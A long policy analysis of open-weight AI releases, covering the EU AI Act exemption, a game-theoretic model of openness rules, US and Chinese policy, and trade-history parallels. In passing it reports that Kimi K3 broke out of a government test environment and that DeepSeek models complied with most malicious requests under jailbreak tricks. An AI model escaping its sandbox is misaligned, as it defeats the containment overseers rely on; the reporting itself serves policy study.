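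| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
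| Test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption mostly saves administrative work. Open developers still have to summarise their training data, which is what even they usually keep back.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also deny the exemption to models whose licences limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. On that reading, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's Large 4 don't qualify. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) write in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the Act denies the exemption to open-source products that make money for their developer. They contrast the Act with Singapore's guidance, which expects an open-source developer to provide everything needed to retrain the model, and with an American bill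 of 2023 that mentioned open-source models without defining them.

A model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm that affects the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer must then notify the Commission, though it can argue that its model doesn't pose this risk.

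Researchers often estimate training computation as six operations per active weight for each token of text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the limit. A model that used slightly more than three times as much computation would lose the exemption, so choosing an open licence would not reduce its developer's duties. The extra duties are also harder to meet for an open model, because its developer depends on users to report incidents and install corrections.

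### How the legal definition of "open" changes what developers release

Qiu and colleagues study such rules with a game between two companies, a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist that will adapt it to one field. A regulator first decides how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (everything public and no restrictions on use), and sets a penalty for models that fall short. The companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue, which equals the model's final performance. Once they agree, the developer chooses how open to be, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

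The specialist's best choice is:

improvement = openness × [1 − s × (1 − openness) − c × openness] ÷ 2

Here s is the developer's share of the revenue and c is the cost of running the model. The specialist can do almost nothing with a nearly closed model, so it hardly improves. The developer's payoff is:

[r × openness + s × (1 − openness)] × final performance − starting performance × openness − c × final performance × (1 − openness) − penalty

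A developer that opens up its model loses part of its revenue share but gains reputation, r, and saves on hosting. It also takes on the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which grows with the model's strength. It pays the penalty only if it stays below the threshold.

The table uses r = 0.1 and c = 0.01, two of the values that Qiu and colleagues try. The rows without a rule give the paper's published results. The other rows apply its formulas to a few invented rules, assuming that the two companies always reach the bargain that maximises the product of their payoffs.

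| Starting performance | Threshold | Penalty | What the developer does | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak) | None | None | Stays closed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | Opens to 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | Stays closed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 (strong) | None | None | Stays closed | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Stays closed | 0.34 | 0.34 |
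| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Opens to 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Releases nothing | 0 | 0 |

The weak developer would gain from a believable promise to open up, because the specialist would then raise the model's performance from 0.1 to about 0.25. But once the specialist had agreed to a generous split, the developer could earn more by staying closed, so the specialist never agrees. A penalty of 0.03 for falling below the regulator's openness threshold makes the promise believable, and both companies end up better off. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.9, the developer would rather pay the same penalty than open up that far, and both companies earn less than they would with no rule.

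The strong developer earns plenty without a specialist's improvements, so it accepts a modest penalty rather than opening its model further. With total revenue of about 1, the penalty has to reach roughly 0.8 before the developer raises its openness to 0.5. The specialist then gains much less than the developer loses. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust both the threshold and the penalty as models improve, and that strict thresholds for strong models mostly waste enforcement effort.

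The game leaves out safety and has only one general-purpose developer, so no rival can undercut that developer with a free model. It still helps explain why the European exemption may matter little at the frontier. A closed developer in Europe can comply by keeping its documents in order, which costs very little compared with a flagship model's revenue. The exemption covers only smaller models, and avoiding that cost could persuade their developers to release the weights.

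### American policy before the summer of 2026

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on open weights that President Biden had requested. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls for the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the controls in May, before companies had to comply.

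The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by encouraging open models, partly because the administration wanted American ones to become the world's standard. The plan proposed cheaper access to computing for startups and academics, but left each developer to decide whether to release its models.

Chinese progress unsettled this position. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred light regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Supporters of the drafts regained influence after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon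 Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Another option was to make American companies liable for the Chinese models they host.

A ban on Chinese models would leave more customers for an American open model, which could make releasing one more attractive to American developers. But it would also remove much of the pressure to release. Competition from DeepSeek, for example, seems to have been one reason OpenAI published gpt-oss.

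Supporters of restrictions can point to a 2025 study by the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the study found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study, so open weights were not the cause. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

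Opponents doubt that a ban would make anyone safer. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that the rest of the world would go on using and improving the models while American researchers lost track of them. Startups that build on cheap models would bear most of the cost. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese makers took over markets abroad.

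### The letter of 24 July

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and groups published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter asking lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", as quoted in Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only major American lab that had not, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Constantin adds that Anthropic had made much the same argument in June, when the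 government cut off Anthropic's models.

A signature is weak evidence of what a company wants. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed. OpenAI said publicly that both open and closed models have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Many other signatories had commercial reasons too. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

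After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, at least for the time being. Officials reportedly still favoured bans on particular Chinese models over a blanket ban.

### Exempt from testing

In June President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it. On 4 August the White House told the main American labs how the testing would work, and exempted open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports the exemption for Chinese models, and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that it also covers American ones. The tests are for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Xinhua says open models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply. These details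 of the testing come from unnamed participants, because the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

This exemption contradicts Tse and colleagues' advice to set stricter limits for open models. It was also a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. The exemption probably has little effect on release decisions, because a company that published its best model's weights to avoid a month of voluntary tests would lose far more in sales than the saved time is worth.

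### Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models without requiring anyone to release one. It would require the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from using them, help startups, and publish comparisons with models from "foreign adversaries", including their security risks. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, as his office announced in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as in committee, and there seems to have been no vote since then. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

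Other bills could make release harder. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would make large frontier developers hire outside auditors every six months and disclose their risk assessments before each release, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An open developer could stay under that limit if most of the money from its models goes to other companies that host them, though Meta could not. The safety rules are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is rewriting after the Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

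Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This power would matter most for open weights, because the government would have to use it before release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

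### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes antitrust protection as a different reward for releasing model weights. The leading American labs want Congress to grant this protection so they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Any lab that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had found them safe enough.

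The schedule matters because companies can't plan around American open releases, which are occasional and voluntary. Chinese developers release more regularly and on looser terms. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese ones carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones. The Manhattan Institute expects regular American releases to draw users away from Chinese models and to keep prices low, because several hosts would compete to serve the same weights.

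The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. The gap between open and closed models averages about four months, so if a lab waited six months to release a model's weights, the model would arrive about two months behind its Chinese competitors. To beat them, the lab would have to publish within four months, while it was still selling the model or something very like it. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October, so losing 1% of them to free copies would cost $810 million a year. Unless the antitrust protection is worth more than that, Anthropic would do better to decline the deal.

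Releasing weights would also expose the labs to more of the distillation they want to prevent. Labs that cooperate on security could end up agreeing on prices or release dates, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. The deal also gives the labs a reason to offer a model just good enough to count as capable, so someone would have to define that standard and keep raising it.

### Can anyone trace a release to these rules?

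The US government has changed how some closed models are released. The June export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 forced Anthropic to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Two people told CNBC that by July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases.

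There is no comparably clear case of policy affecting a release of open weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks after the 2025 Action Plan, but it had promised in March to release an open model. Meta released Muse Glimmer six days after the White House meeting on testing, but it had said in April that it hoped to release open versions, and Glimmer was far too weak to need the tests.

In the best-known European example, Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to those models. The example rests on Meta's own explanation, and Meta had a reason to blame the rules because it was campaigning to loosen them at the time. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly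 about training on users' data under privacy law.

Licence terms offer a way to test whether the European exemption influences developers without relying on what companies claim. In Qiu and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a developer that responds to the rule makes its model exactly as open as the legal definition requires. But in autumn 2026, Meta, Moonshot and Mistral chose terms that the Commission's guidelines exclude, and Mistral, a European company, gave up a licence that met them. Either these companies valued the exemption less than the hosting revenue they wanted to protect, or their models had passed 10^25 FLOP and were already ineligible for it.

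The computing limit could provide a second test. If the exemption influences developers, open models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders could check this only if developers published how much computation they use in training, and several of the largest no longer do.

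## Why have Chinese developers released weights, and will new export rules stop them?

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover the largest and strongest Chinese models. How DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai respond depends partly on why they published weights. A company that published them to find customers abroad will want to continue, while one that needs more revenue may welcome a reason to stop.

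### Why they opened up

Chinese developers started well behind American ones, which fits the hypothesis that followers release their weights because they have little to lose. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also doubted that secrecy would help. He told 36Kr in 2024 that closed models give only temporary protection in a fast-changing field, and that even OpenAI's approach "can't prevent others from catching up". Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who co-founded Z.ai, warned a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening despite the excitement over open Chinese models. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

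Trailing other developers is now a weaker explanation for why Chinese developers release weights. In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot still published the model's weights.

Openness also helps Chinese developers win trust abroad, because a foreign company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send private data to a service in China. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that publishing weights won Chinese developers trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition but reduced their revenue. Mondaq reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the starting point for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. According to Inc. Russia, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says it halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM. But low prices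 could explain much of this adoption without any trust. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5.1.

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of the advanced chips they need to train models and serve customers. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, told the January conference that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", and that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing to research. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists this shortage among the reasons Chinese developers release weights. Once the weights are public, foreign hosts can use their own chips to serve customers.

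A developer short of chips could instead license its weights privately to a few foreign hosts for a fee. Moonshot's licence combines the two approaches, since its agreements with large hosts let it earn money from chips it doesn't own.

Competition at home best explains when several companies began releasing weights. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, argued in April 2024 that open models would fall further behind closed ones. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next main model. Moonshot, which had made its name with a closed chatbot, published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Webster notes that the attention DeepSeek received showed other startups how openness could help them find investors and staff. ByteDance has mostly kept its best Doubao models closed. Its apps already reach hundreds of millions of people, so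 it needs the publicity less.

Alibaba also has its cloud business to promote. Joe Tsai, its co-founder and chairman, has described open models as a way to spread AI applications that need cloud computing.

The state has encouraged openness, but there is little sign that it started the trend. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing technology in general. He thinks DeepSeek's success probably surprised many Chinese officials. He also argues that the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must have found the risk acceptable. Government permission was necessary, but ByteDance had the same permission and faced the same chip shortage, and it released much less. Neither factor therefore explains why some companies were more open than others.

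### What the ministries proposed

In Announcement 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Chinese law lets companies export most technology freely after recording the contract. They need a licence to export restricted technology and can't export prohibited technology.

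The rules would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm. The prohibited technologies include AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, military or core government systems. They also include models offered as a service after training on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law. The restricted technologies include tools that help find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, software that coordinates more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation for China's minority languages.

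The main restriction for developers of language models covers a model's "core technologies". A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which is another word for weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

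The core technologies include more than the finished weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list intermediate versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to give a foreign partner an unpublished training method, even if it kept the weights in China.

Models trained on "important data" are a separate restricted item. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked. A model is exempt from this item if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training material and the developer meets further conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the data. For a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek V3, the limit would be 14.8 billion tokens if officials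 count in tokens.

The ministries would treat the same restricted model differently depending on how it reaches a foreign customer. The table is based on the Ministry of Commerce's answers, as reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| Route to a foreign customer | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Light version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
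| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let companies export almost as soon as they file. Under the proposal, Moonshot could publish a new model after a short filing but would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished one for a foreign bank. The proposal would therefore be least burdensome for developers that sell access through an API or publish their weights. The automatic licence would cover only restricted technology, so a company could not use it to publish a model that counts as prohibited malware technology.

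The rules are less clear about research. The ministry would leave already published papers outside the controls. Its list of cases for automatic licences includes open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards, but not the publication of new papers. A developer about to describe an important training method might have to ask whether publishing it counts as an export.

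### What already applies

The proposal could still change, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses a technology in China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The rule on ownership follows the case of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026, the Chinese authorities ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

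The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. If it is, the company reports the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, and suggests that this may refer to open-source releases, which people download without signing one. It adds that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with temporary registration, and thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

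The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued final rules since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. Companies currently have to follow only the registration requirement.

### Would Kimi K3 need a licence?

Kimi K3 meets the size test, and meeting one test is enough. Moonshot said when it presented the model that it had 2.8 trillion parameters (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026), which is 40% above the proposed limit.

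It probably doesn't meet the computing test. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. The usual formula, which depends on how many weights a model uses for each token, shows how far away the limit is. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights at a time. If Kimi K3 used the same proportion, it would have about 111 billion active weights, and the amount of text needed to reach the limit would be:

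10^26 ÷ (6 × 111 billion) ≈ 150 trillion tokens

That is about ten times what DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot may use a different proportion, and the formula leaves out later training on tasks, but neither is likely to make up such a large difference. As ChinaTalk points out, the size test is therefore the one that matters for Chinese developers short of chips. But developers choose a model's size, so they could avoid it by designing a model just below two trillion parameters.

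The ranking test is much harder to apply, because the ministries name no ranking body and rankings often differ. Kimi K3 would have met the ranking test in July, when it was third on Artificial Analysis's index and first on the coding leaderboard that Mondaq mentions. ChinaTalk translates the criteria as overall performance, specialised abilities, global usage, safety, training efficiency "or others", so a cheap, popular model could enter the top ten for usage without being especially capable. Because the ranking counts at the time of export, the developer of a smaller model could also avoid the test by waiting a few months until newer models had overtaken it.

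Moonshot nevertheless needs no licence for Kimi K3's weights, because it published them before the announcement. Inc. Russia reports that the registration rule doesn't apply to them retroactively either. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive. But it covers only what is public, so Moonshot's unpublished training code and the intermediate versions of K3 would still count as core technologies of a model over the limit.

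Accounts of the size test also differ. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes it as covering large models trained on important data. On that reading, Kimi K3 would be covered only if Moonshot had used such data, which outsiders can't check. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size and data as separate grounds for control, and their more detailed accounts are probably right.

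Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro while registration was in force, so whether the rules cover it is a more practical question. The model is built on K3 and is the same size, so it appears to be on the list, but Inc. Russia said in October that it was unknown whether the new regime would apply to its weights. It is also unclear whether the model qualifies for the automatic licences that the ministry has promised for open-source releases, because its commercial limits fail the usual definition of open source. Chinese officials often use the term loosely enough to include open weights, but an agreement with a foreign host also looks like the licensing that companies now have to register.

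### How the companies responded

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week of the announcement, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax told Reuters its registration covered the open release and foreign licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. Registering is different from obtaining a licence, though some headlines called this an approval. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the state media account named no model versions or destination countries.

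The registrations are weak evidence of how the controls affect the largest models, because ChinaTalk found no DeepSeek model over two trillion parameters, though it expects the next ones to exceed that size. DeepSeek may have registered because its models rank highly in usage or because of the items on AI agents.

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max but withheld those of the latest edition of its flagship model, the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote on 17 November. Customers can use the full version of the newer model only through Alibaba's service.

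Several companies also reduced their models' ability to attack computer systems. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were weaker at attack and better at defence. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Even so, K3.1 Pro did better than K3 on Moonshot's own test of cyber skills. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. In August, Z.ai instead reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights.

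### Rules or revenue?

The proposed rules alone don't explain Alibaba's decision. They would give new open-source releases an automatic licence, and Moonshot published a model of similar size to Alibaba's largest under the same temporary rules. Alibaba was also already keeping some Qwen models API-only before the announcement.

The rules may still have contributed. Alibaba was among the companies at meetings about limiting foreign access to advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July. In September it said it would develop models with five to ten trillion parameters, up to five times the limit, so the controls would apply to it repeatedly. A company unsure how officials will treat such models has a reason to build its business around the API, which the ministries would not restrict.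 Alibaba could have withheld the weights for both reasons, and nothing it has made public shows how much each mattered.

Moonshot has kept releasing its weights despite strong financial reasons to withhold them. It raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and may list in Hong Kong early in 2027. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company wants sales to reach an annual rate of $2 billion by the end of 2026, about twice the rate it passed in August. Moonshot used licence terms to protect its hosting revenue. MiniMax also registered to keep publishing, despite its falling share price. So far, companies under financial pressure have mostly attached conditions to their weights rather than withholding them.

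The reductions in cyber ability are more likely to be partly due to the government, because companies with very different businesses made them within a few weeks. A weaker model is also less likely to be prohibited under the proposal, which might cover models that could attack critical systems. But the announcement came too late to have directly caused Moonshot's decision, because Moonshot presented K3.1 Pro eight days later and developers have to remove cybersecurity data before training. Moonshot could still have known about the proposal before the announcement, because the ministry says it consulted the main companies first, and state media date the drafting to the first half of the year.

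Developers had other reasons for caution in the same months. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Even without an export rule, any developer planning to sell its models abroad would want to avoid a reputation for unsafe models.

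### A shutdown in preparation, or control with openness kept?

Those who expect China to close off its best models can point to the talks before the announcement. From about June, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to models, including unreleased ones. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits covered both closed and open models. One said officials also considered making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a filing, while developers would have to withhold the most sensitive frontier models from the public or limit them to domestic users.

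The catalogue's past uses also support this reading. ChinaTalk describes it as a list of technologies, such as rare earth processing, that other countries depend on China for and that the government can withhold for leverage. In 2020 officials added algorithms to it after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. The Hong Kong commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (HK01, 2026) welcomes the AI items as leverage against American chip controls, but says China isn't closing its doors.

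The government says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control while supporting openness. The Ministry of Commerce said that its aims included encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technology, and that the revision targeted no particular country. The state media account that reported the registrations said the catalogue was meant to "define boundaries". In November, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, accused foreign media of ignoring what the policy leaves open.

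Official statements are weak evidence of intentions, but the text of the proposal supports this one. The automatic licence for open-source releases is much milder than the measures officials reportedly discussed in the summer. The controls don't cover services provided through an API, and the ministries say they will remove outdated technologies from the list. Officials who planned to end open releases would have had little reason to write an exemption for them.

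Webster, writing two months before the announcement, thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He noted that President Xi Jinping's July speech praising open source also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. He thought fear of political dissent was unlikely to lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests seemed to him a more plausible trigger.

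The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the government is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now. The proposal would require a licence for any new open release of a covered model, even if officials grant it automatically, and the conditions for this faster procedure were still incomplete when Akin reviewed them in November. If the ministries adopt the rules as written, they could later stop open releases of the strongest models by withdrawing the faster procedure, without adding anything to the catalogue. Like Britain's old bans on exporting machinery, this would come too late for anything that had already left the country.

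## What does the history of trade suggest about when openness lasts?

Developers have released the weights of large language models for only a few years, too short a time to show how long the practice will last. Countries have opened and closed their markets for centuries. Trade became more open for much of the nineteenth century, much less open in the 1930s and more open again after 1945, and economists and historians have studied why. Cutting tariffs (taxes on imports) differs from publishing a model, so a pattern in trade is at most a hint about AI. The comparison is stronger where countries and AI developers have the same incentive.

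### Slumps and tariffs

A large country can gain by taxing imports, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there and so pay part of the tax. Estimates of the tariff that would benefit a country most range from 20% to 62%, according to World Commerce Review's *Redrawing the global trade map*. Before Donald Trump's first term, most actual tariffs were only 3% to 4%, and economists attribute the gap to fear of a trade war. The usual assumption, according to Buzard (2016), is that without strong outside enforcement, each country cooperates because it expects its partners to cooperate later, or to punish it if it cheats.

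Bagwell and Staiger (2003), in *Protection and the Business Cycle*, used this idea to explain why tariffs might rise in recessions. In their model a trade agreement holds only while:

gain from cheating now ≤ value of future cooperation

A slump can break a trade agreement. Suppose, using invented figures, that cheating gains a country 20 cents for every dollar of this year's trade, and that the resulting trade war costs it 1 cent per dollar of trade in every later year. At an interest rate of 6%, those later losses are worth 25.5 cents today if trade grows by 2% a year, so the country keeps its promise. If trade stops growing, they are worth only 16.7 cents, so the country gains by cheating. The partners can save the agreement by allowing a somewhat higher tariff during the slump, which leaves each of them less to gain by cheating.

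A brief surge in imports can have the same effect. If this year's trade jumps by 30% and then falls back, a country gains 26 cents by cheating, while its later losses are still worth 25.5 cents. For similar reasons, Bagwell and Staiger (1988) predicted in *A Theory of Managed Trade* that governments would keep tariffs low in normal times and add special protection when trade surged.

AI developers have no such agreement to break. DeepSeek doesn't publish weights in return for Alibaba's, and no rival punishes a company that stops. A slump can still make later gains worth less to a developer, but Bagwell and Staiger's explanation depends on the threat of retaliation, so it applies to AI releases only by analogy.

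Countries responded very differently to the slump of the 1930s, the usual example of a downturn that closed markets. Eichengreen and Irwin (2010), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, trace the worst of the closure to a financial crisis in the summer of 1931, a year after the United States had raised its tariffs. A large Austrian bank failed, foreign lending to Germany dried up, and in September Britain left the gold standard, under which a country promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. As many as twenty other countries followed, and their goods became cheaper abroad. Countries still on gold couldn't cut interest rates to revive their economies without losing gold, so they restricted imports instead.

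| Group | Currency | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling bloc, such as Britain and Sweden | Left gold, and the currency fell | Small tariff rises, except in Britain |
| Gold bloc, such as France and Switzerland | Stayed on gold until 1935 or 1936 | Higher tariffs and import quotas |
| Exchange-control countries, such as Germany and Hungary | Kept the official gold value | Officials rationed foreign currency, and imports fell about 23% further than output would predict |

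Eichengreen and Irwin compared changes in tariffs and currencies in up to 40 countries between 1928 and 1935. Their simplest estimate implies that, if two countries had 10% tariffs and one let its currency lose 40% of its gold value, the one that stayed on gold raised its tariff by about 4 percentage points more. Estimates that try to rule out reverse causation put the difference at 6 to 17 points, but they are less precise. In the simplest estimate, currency changes explain only about a ninth of the variation in tariffs, so other factors mattered a lot. Britain brought in a general 10% tariff in February 1932, after leaving gold, because the Conservatives had long wanted one and the government feared that foreigners would withdraw their money.

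The timing of tariff cuts after countries left gold supports the argument. France, for example, devalued its currency in September 1936 and cut its tariffs by 15% to 20% the next month.

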